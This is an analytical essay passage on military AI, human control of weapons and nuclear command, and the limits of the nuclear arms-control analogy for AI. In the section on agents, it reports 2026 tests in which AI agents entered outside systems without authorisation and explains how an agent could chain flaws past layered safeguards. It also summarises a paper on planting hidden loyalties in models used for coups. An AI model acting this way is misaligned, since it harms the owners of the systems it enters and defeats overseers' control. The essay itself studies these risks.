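| Mistakes | Vary from one commander to the next | Repeat in every copy |

### A battery at a port

Suppose a missile battery protects a port against low-flying cruise missiles. Its radar detects them 25 kilometres away, and they fly at 250 metres per second, so the crew has 100 seconds to stop them. If the operator needs 15 seconds to check each track and order a shot, he can deal with six missiles, but twelve arriving together would take three minutes. His commander therefore switches the battery to automatic. It will fire at anything within 25 kilometres that is flying low towards the port at more than 200 metres per second and does not respond to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft.

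That evening a damaged friendly fighter flies home low over the port at 220 metres per second, with its transponder dead. It meets every condition, so the battery fires. An officer with advance authority and the same written rules might have fired too, or he might have noticed that the aircraft was alone and heading for its own base, and let it pass even though the rules allowed him to shoot. Automation does better in other cases, such as when a frightened officer might fire at a slow civilian aircraft that the program would ignore.

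Whoever picked the figure of 200 metres per second, perhaps months earlier and in another country, largely decided what would happen to the fighter. That choice also affects every other battery with the same settings. If thirty crews each misread such a track one time in twenty, on average one or two of them will make the mistake, whereas thirty batteries running the same software with the same settings will either all make it or all avoid it. An enemy who learns the settings can get past all thirty by flying at 190 metres per second.

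In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were very broad, covering missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited contact with other units. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person ordered the shot, within the rules, after the software had labelled the aircraft a missile on his screen.

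### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officers can exercise that judgement when they choose the area, set the conditions and switch the weapon on, so a person need not approve each shot.

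Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if a person supervises them, so the battery at the port would probably need no special review. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new instructions. A weapon designed to attack only targets that an operator has selected must not choose new ones if it loses its link to the operator.

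The directive is policy that a defence secretary can change. Congress has mainly asked for information. It requires the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days and, until 2029, to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

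### Fewer people who can refuse

A leader who wants to run a war in person has always needed a large staff to find targets and turn decisions into orders. AI could shrink that staff. For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Georgetown University researcher Emelia Probasco studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of the Maven system. She reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could roughly match the one of more than 2,000 that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison rests on exercises, where nobody was seriously jamming the network, so it may overstate Maven's performance. Even a much smaller reduction in staff would let a general direct more strikes through fewer people.

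Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They argue that nobody can seize a country alone, because a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse, stall or tell a journalist. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the head of the army's special forces was among those who did not do what he wanted. The general later testified that the president had told him to drag lawmakers out of parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people's consent.

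Forethought's paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt. A few people could also keep sole access to a model so good at strategy, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could resist them.

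The argument is about future AI that could replace people in most military and government work. No army yet has machines that could hold a capital city without soldiers. Drones still need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and those people could refuse too. AI is closer to replacing people in surveillance and staff work, because that work is mostly handling information. It could probably replace many of the analysts who identify a leader's opponents well before it could replace the police who arrest them.

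Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to follow the law rather than one person's orders, and want several independent bodies to share control of it. This conflicts with the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute. Removing a model's refusals keeps it from blocking lawful orders by mistake, but also removes one of the few obstacles to a leader who no longer needs human cooperation. The best compromise may be to give a court or legislature a say in what military models refuse, but no country seems to have done this.

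### Broken links and chosen thresholds

A headquarters can only direct units it can reach. Jamming in Ukraine has already shifted decisions to the drones themselves, and a war between larger powers would probably do more damage to satellites and cables. An army that made every unit wait for orders from the centre would be easy to paralyse, so even leaders who like central control have a reason to permit some local autonomy. Their attention is also limited, so if software offers them a thousand targets an hour, they have to delegate the choice or approve the targets in bulk.

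American purchasing has moved in the same direction. In July 2025 Hegseth let colonels and navy captains buy and test small drones themselves. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026), and a four-star officer would lead it (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Each armed service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

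The new command would centralise some things and decentralise others. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, it would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. The project leading up to it would move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. Those decisions mainly concern what to buy and how to adapt it. If the plan works, the offices between the command and those units will lose the most influence. The command is still about a year away, and the announcement did not settle who may order an autonomous weapon to attack.

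Software designers and the staff officers who work with them gain influence whichever way formal authority moves. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a machine-learning system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said they often approved a name after about 20 seconds, which they spent mostly checking that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Someone who had worked with the data science team said the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

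If the officers' account is right, a list of a thousand names would include about a hundred people wrongly marked, and one officer could approve the whole list in under six hours. The data scientists who chose the examples, and whoever set the cut-off score, would have had more effect on who died than the officer did, even though he would formally be the person in the chain of command who decided.

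AI therefore seems to strengthen senior commanders and leaders where communications work and most of the information is already digital, as in a targeting headquarters, and to strengthen local units where links are likely to fail. A government's leader could see a great deal in peacetime, then find a few days into a war that nobody can recall the machines.

### Where AI enters nuclear command

Militaries can use AI in several parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). For early warning, it can sort satellite and radar signals and estimate whether a flash is a missile launch. Planners can use it to match weapons to targets and update strike plans. For decision-makers, it can summarise reports, list options and predict how an enemy would respond. It can also detect intruders on a network or find a new route for a message when a relay fails. Governments publish very little about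 which of these jobs machine learning already does.

Nuclear command has depended on ordinary computers for decades, and those computers have produced serious errors. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack. Engineers can inspect a conventional program like that line by line after a failure, but they may never learn exactly why a trained model made an error.

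*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. It focused more on what people would believe about AI than on machines launching missiles. If a government thinks a rival's software can find its mobile missiles, it may disperse them early or hand over launch authority sooner, even if the software does not work. Some participants hoped reliable AI advisers might reduce the risk by helping leaders avoid misjudgements.

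American officials want AI in warning and planning but say they will not let it decide whether to launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would give leaders more time and better information but must never make decisions for them. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop nuclear use. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. This reluctance predates modern AI, as Soviet leaders reportedly rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter.

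### Promises of human control

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The commitment's reference to "informing" a decision covers the warning and analysis that leaders receive as well as the order itself.

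President Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that China's official summary echoed the point. It was the first time the two countries had jointly addressed AI and nuclear weapons. But a state could keep this promise while letting AI run its entire warning system, with no one checking the results, as long as a person gave the final order.

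A year later, the UN General Assembly went much further in Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. The Assembly's concerns included automation bias, intrusion, false outputs and shorter decision times.

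The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). No state with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

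France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it took note of their own promise of human control, and China abstained even though it cited China's statement with Biden. The vote therefore does not show that these governments want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to the resolution's reach over the whole command system, to the reporting or to its language on disarmament. The United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, saying it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the two American votes as part of the same outlook.

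The broader resolution passed anyway and led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such meeting on military AI under UN auspices. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) notes that India has also told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions.

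| Date | Who | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements after a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Actions that carry out the president's nuclear orders | Statement of policy in law |
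| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |
| November 2026 | United States, China | "Major military actions", in the American account | Officials' remarks |

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

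According to Frudd, Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If the agreement requires people to be involved in every military decision, the battery at the port could not use its automatic mode. But if it requires them only for the launch of a major operation, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets all day.

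China's account is vaguer. Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a similar Xinhua sentence alongside Bessent's words. Unlike Bessent's, Xi's sentence does not specifically mention military decisions, so Beijing could honour it without changing anything in its armed forces. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

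On 11 November, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that China, Russia and the United States were holding separate talks to agree on controlling the use of AI in the nuclear field. Eight days later, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

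All three governments published similar versions of the text (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious or binding (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The three governments may have tried and failed to agree on AI, or they may have left the subject for the dialogue. Russia has joined neither the American and Chinese promise of 2024 nor the understanding of 2026.

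### Agents outside their instructions

Promises of human control assume that AI systems will stay within the limits people set, but in several tests in 2026 they did not. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cyber evaluation. An agent is a model that can take many steps on its own towards a goal, such as writing and running programs. Anthropic also reported that its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. None of these agents controlled weapons, and some of the tests had faulty settings, but the developers had not authorised what the agents did.

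Agents like these make the "never" half of the always/never dilemma harder. Engineers met the one-in-a-billion standard for accidental detonations by combining barriers that fail for different reasons. If three independent barriers each fail once in a thousand times, all three will fail together once in a billion times. Multiplying the odds this way is wrong if an agent is working its way around the barriers, because it may use one flaw to reach a second barrier and then a third. The combined risk could then be close to that of the weakest barrier alone.

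Testing cannot easily show that an AI system is reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. A model that behaves well in a simulation might behave differently in a war, and each new version would need new trials. A physical barrier that the software cannot change, such as a switch with no connection to the network, therefore gives much better protection than an instruction to the model. An AI planning tool used in nuclear command should have no way to send a launch message, however well it has performed in tests.

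### What a person's approval is worth

In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, was on duty when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The sensors had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. Petrov had information that did not come from the satellite computer, and he had some freedom to reject its warning.

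AI could easily remove the first of these advantages. Suppose that satellites and ground radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years, so an officer who sees two alarms has good reason to take them seriously. Now suppose that one program processes both sets of signals, and a single fault in it can trigger both alarms. The officer might then see matching false alarms every few years, and his screen would look the same as if two independent systems had each raised an alarm.

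A person's approval still has some value even when the software has shaped everything he knows. It means someone can answer for the decision, and a person might refuse on moral grounds to carry out an order even when the software's analysis is correct. But approval prevents errors only if the approver can discover that the software is wrong. If a targeting system recommends a thousand strikes and a hundred are mistaken, reviewers who catch half of the mistakes will still approve fifty mistaken strikes, and reviewers who catch one in twenty will approve ninety-five.

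Armed forces could measure how well officers catch an AI's mistakes. Airport scanners occasionally show staff an image of a fake weapon in a real bag to see whether they notice. A military headquarters could similarly insert deliberately wrong recommendations into exercises and count how many its officers rejected, and at what speed they stopped rejecting them. A promise to keep a human "in the loop" would mean more if it included these results. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

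An American president is in a worse position than a targeting officer to check the software's output. He may have only minutes, will probably never have faced a real warning before, and cannot examine the satellite data himself, so he is mostly judging whether to believe the people briefing him. The software therefore has to be checked earlier, by officers at Strategic Command and North American air defence who can still read the satellite and radar signals separately and have practised telling their superiors that the computer is wrong.

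## 2019 to 2026: does the nuclear arms control analogy survive?

People who want international rules for AI often start from the nuclear ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both pointed to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, as a model. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the Cold War hotline. Many specialists think such comparisons mislead, mainly because of who holds the technology. Their argument runs as follows:

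1. Nuclear arms control worked because a few states controlled the weapons.
2. No small group of states controls military AI.
3. Therefore the lessons of nuclear arms control do not apply to military AI.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Even if control by a few states helped the nuclear treaties succeed, other conditions might have helped too. An objector has to show that nothing useful in nuclear arms control could work without control by a few states, which is a much stronger claim.

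### What the nuclear treaties depended on

The first premise, that governments controlled nuclear weapons, is false if "controlled" means that leaders kept a tight grip on every weapon. When the United States signed the 1963 test ban, its commanders held advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The premise is closer to the truth if it means that governments owned what they agreed to limit, because a government can destroy its own missiles without asking anyone else at home. But ownership alone did not produce agreements. In 1946 the United States owned every atomic bomb in the world, and the Baruch Plan still failed.

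In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison put more weight on shared danger. They write that each superpower could suffer if terrorists or rogue officers got hold of a weapon in the other's territory, so each had a reason to explain its safeguards to the other. Later, neither could attack without being destroyed in return, and building more missiles offered no way to win, so a limit on missiles took little away from either side that it could have used.

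AI may offer no such basis for restraint, whoever owns it. Daley points out that an AI race might end with one side holding a lasting monopoly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz reviews, think rivals could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed at dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur has to act before a rival achieves dominance, based on an estimate of how close a secret project is to that goal.

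### How the objectors describe AI

Kissinger and Allison list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they counted missiles. It also changes too fast for negotiations that last years. Yet Kissinger and Allison call the nuclear era "the best guidance available" and want an agency comparable to the IAEA, so they reject the analogy only in part. They rule out asking a great power to do without AI, arguing that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor would use to threaten its survival.

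Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. They count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments, and describe development as spread over tens of firms and countries. A year earlier, Kissinger and Allison saw only two countries able to train the most sophisticated models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because many firms build useful models but few can build the largest. Washington and Beijing could therefore settle most questions about the biggest training runs between themselves, but not who puts image recognition on a drone.

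The line between civil and military nuclear technology is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest when they argue that AI has no equivalent. They describe reprocessing plutonium as having no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations. Enriching uranium to about 4 per cent, enough for a power reactor, takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Nuclear technology is easy to police partly because governments spent decades making the line usable, with inspectors who measure enrichment levels and track material.

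Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz make a narrower criticism in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is useful across the whole economy and has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium. A few firms dominate advanced chips, but Kahn and Horowitz expect this to be temporary. They also argue that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

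The point about gradual value is a good argument against copying the NPT, which exists to stop countries from getting a first bomb, but a weaker one against copying the missile treaties. The superpowers had thousands of warheads when they limited their missiles, so a small violation would have given either side only a small advantage, and each could tolerate some doubt about the other's compliance. If the military value of AI is gradual, an imperfectly verified limit might be tolerable for the same reason. Kahn and Horowitz accept that superintelligence could be an exception because it might give its first owner a lasting lead, though they call the idea unproven.

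Kahn and Horowitz recommend standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead of nuclear models. This makes sense for civilian products. But the convention that created that organisation excludes military aircraft, so the example gives little guidance on what armies should do.

### Telling military from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a more general explanation in a 2023 article, "Dual Use Deception". *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) applies it to AI, as does Daley. The theory has two variables. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how deeply the technology is embedded in armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines what else inspectors will see. Agreement is hardest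 when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply embedded, because inspectors must then search places full of secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Daley uses two examples from Vaynman and Volpe. A missile silo stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, so a rival can check it by satellite. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Inspectors have to enter the plant to find out which, and they may see a valuable commercial process there.

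AI-enabled weapons vary on both counts. A finished attack drone is recognisable by its explosive charge, but its guidance computer may be identical to one in a warehouse robot, and a software update could quickly let it choose its own targets. A targeting program has little civilian use, but checking it would mean reading the intelligence it works on. A general-purpose model is the worst case because the same file can answer customers' complaints and draft a strike plan. As Shaw and colleagues put it, the danger depends much less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and what decisions it may influence.

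A large data centre falls in between, because it is easy to find but it is hard to tell from outside what it is doing. According to Daley, monitors checking a training run might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and the training itself. They could then learn which sites do national security work and how a company organises its most valuable process.

Hickey, in a study included in Hatz's review, concludes from the INF Treaty that engineers should make restricted and permitted AI systems easier to tell apart. For example, an army might keep target selection in a sealed module that inspectors could find, but it would have to give up the convenience of changing the weapon by software alone.

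In this theory, private ownership is an obstacle only because wide commercial use of a technology exposes more companies to inspection.

### Two treaties, two kinds of factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest evidence that private ownership alone does not defeat arms control. It has been in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans chemical weapons completely. Its inspectors regularly visit private factories, under a system that works roughly like this:

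1. The treaty lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, are in the first. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks, is in the second. Phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics, is in the third.
2. A plant that handles more than a set amount has to report it to its government. The threshold is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for phosgene.
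3. The government passes these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.
4. OPCW inspectors visit some of the larger plants at short notice, compare records with equipment, and may take samples.

The OPCW made about 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic. It also found ways to protect trade secrets, such as a "blinded" mode in which its instruments report only whether a sample matches a chemical relevant to the treaty. The main American chemical trade association helped test the inspections and supported ratification, partly because treaty members would restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

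AI companies might also support a treaty. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic as urging its rivals towards AI arms control. But AI companies mostly choose what to disclose, whereas chemical companies are legally required to report. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes but AI Companies Are Not Answering* notes that AI laboratories publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but say much less about chemical attacks.

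The chemical weapons treaty has sometimes failed. OPCW investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and members have never used their right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site. The ban was also fairly easy for armies to accept, because soldiers can wear protection against gas, and explosives usually work better. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether limits on military AI are feasible as well as desirable, and they think the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons best illustrates what makes states want a limit. States abolished chemical weapons, which they could do without, but kept nuclear weapons, which they considered vital. Most armies probably consider AI vital too.

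The Biological Weapons Convention, a harder case, has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992. The Soviet state owned the whole programme, so no private company was involved in the breach.

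Governments negotiated for years over adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Fujimoto and Benz blame conditions that also apply to AI, including the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and equipment that has both peaceful and hostile uses. They expect AI to be harder still, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

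Another important difference between the two treaties is how much material a weapons programme needs. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so a rule that starts at one tonne can catch a serious programme, but a small vial of bacteria can grow into any amount. Training a leading model is more like making chemical weapons, since it takes a large plant and a lot of material, while a trained model is more like the vial because it can be copied any number of times.

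### What the defenders want from the comparison

Most defenders of the nuclear comparison accept these differences and look to it for lessons rather than a ready-made treaty. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from the nuclear record. The first two are that institutions that establish a norm can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can start arms control moving. The third is that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Maas therefore considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate, though many supporters of AI arms control favour them.

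Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, as Hatz summarises it, describes how serious people discussed giving the bomb to an international body between 1944 and 1951. The shock of the bomb created a temporary political opportunity for an idea that would normally have sounded naive, but secrecy damaged the debate and the trust that cooperation needed. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing too much from one case. AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, and several works in Hatz's review give this as a reason why governments do not agree about its risks.

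Hatz concludes from 43 works that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows which policies are unlikely to work, and makes bold proposals thinkable. This is a persuasive defence of the research, but the standard is very easy to meet. Even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI counts as a useful lesson, whereas a diplomat needs to know which measures would work.

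Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military AI, to avoid holding back civilian research. They suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than elsewhere, a hypothesis they leave for researchers to test. In practice, however, armed forces often use models that companies trained for general use. A limit on military training would not have covered Claude, which a company trained commercially, or the DeepSeek models that Chinese units have sought.

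Shaw and colleagues propose acting earlier and involving AI companies. In April 2026 they helped organise a meeting of more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including human control of nuclear use and a duty on AI developers to help anticipate risks. They plan a second meeting for April 2027. Official diplomacy looked less promising, as the NPT review conference in spring 2026 ended without agreement and negotiators had already cut every reference to AI from the draft.

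Early restraint is rare. *Controlling Tomorrow*, first posted in 2019, suggests that this is because states keep new technology secret to stop it from spreading, and the secrecy also hides how close their rivals are. The paper argues that by the time the leader learns this, most technologies are already emerging. AI may be a partial exception, because companies advertise their models' test scores. But they can keep their best models to themselves, and the voluntary process at Asilomar doesn't require them to reveal what they have.

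### The comparison, one function at a time

"Nuclear arms control" covers several activities, each of which depends on different conditions. The table lists the main obstacle a government faces in applying each one to military AI.

| Function | Nuclear example | Main obstacle for military AI | What could still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting weapons | Satellites counted silos and submarine tubes | Poor verifiability: copying a model leaves nothing outside to count | Limits on large uncrewed ships and aircraft |
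| Controlling inputs | Suppliers restricted plutonium and enriched uranium | Wide availability: drone parts are common, and running a published model takes few chips | Slowing the training of the largest models |
| Inspecting sites | Inspectors measured nuclear material and missiles | Poor verifiability: the same software can serve any purpose | Checks on chip numbers and declared training runs |
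| Barring transfer | NPT members promised not to spread or acquire weapons | Wide availability: nobody can recall published weights | Limits on closed models and complete weapons |
| Technical locks | A stolen bomb was hard to use without its code | Wide availability: an attacker can experiment on endless copies | Locks on hardware and on models that a supplier hosts |
| Crisis communication | The hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement | Poor verifiability: a rival cannot check an explanation of a software error | Most of the nuclear practice |
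| Bans on particular uses | The test ban stopped explosions in the atmosphere | Poor verifiability: a strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target | Bans on uses that armies can do without |

Private ownership adds work to these functions, but it is not the main obstacle to any of them. A government has to pass laws, license companies and make them admit inspectors, and a powerful company may resist. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to supervise them. Klyman and Piliero suggest the same rule for AI, which would make a country responsible for a catastrophe that one of its companies caused.

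The obstacles also differ between kinds of AI. Site inspections might work for a training centre but not for a drone workshop. Transfer rules could cover a closed model, but would probably become much less effective within months, once open models caught up.

### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, a former White House technology adviser, has said the United States and its competitors need "the permissive action link for AI". He means a safety device that each side would want the other to have. Klyman and Piliero support the idea and say the Americans shared permissive action links, their nuclear locks, with the Soviet Union. The best-known step in that sharing was McNaughton's 1962 speech, in which he described the locks but did not hand over a design.

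That difference is central to Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex device takes much more trust, because engineers from both countries must work together and each side risks exposing sensitive information. In 2007 the New York Times reported that the United States had helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons but had not given it these locks. American officials worried about legal limits on sharing weapons technology, and Pakistani officials feared a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their bombs.

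An AI lock would raise the same suspicion, and it would be weaker than a nuclear lock because models can be copied. Some nuclear locks disable the bomb after several wrong codes, so a thief gets only a few guesses. Someone with a stolen or published model can start again with a new copy after each failed attempt. If one attempt succeeds, that person can share the unlocked model with everyone else. Fujimoto and Benz recommend more research on safeguards that resist tampering.

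Locks make more sense when they protect something physical. A large armed drone could refuse to arm without a code, and a company that hosts a model could require approval before anyone used it for targeting. An infantry unit with thousands of $600 drones would have little use for such a lock, particularly when jamming might block the code.

### Rules about conduct

Klyman and Piliero would focus mainly on rules about behaviour, which can last longer than rules about particular machines. Their main example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, without limiting the ships themselves. They suggest adapting the agreement's advance warnings of dangerous manoeuvres to cover AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

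Crisis communication fits AI well because it does not require anyone to count or lock anything, but it does require a government to know what happened. If a company's system caused the incident, the government may first have to ask the company, and the answer may still not convince anyone. Fujimoto and Benz cite AI policy researcher Chris Meserole's warning that it would be very hard to calm a crisis after an AI accident that looked like an attack. It is harder for a general to explain why a model failed, or to promise that it will not fail again, than to explain that a pilot misread a map.

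Bans on particular uses have a mixed history. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had adopted them as standard equipment. The ban seems to have held, even though it has no inspectors and private companies make lasers all over the world. Armies lost little by accepting it. A 1930s rule on submarine warfare did not hold. The main naval powers had agreed that a submarine should normally make sure a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking the ship. Germany broke the rule on the first day of its war with Britain in 1939, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

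Klyman and Piliero also cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would probably hold, like the laser ban, because leaders already want to keep that decision. A ban on drones that choose their own targets could be abandoned, like the submarine rule, if jamming put countries that complied at a disadvantage.

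### If rivals cheat

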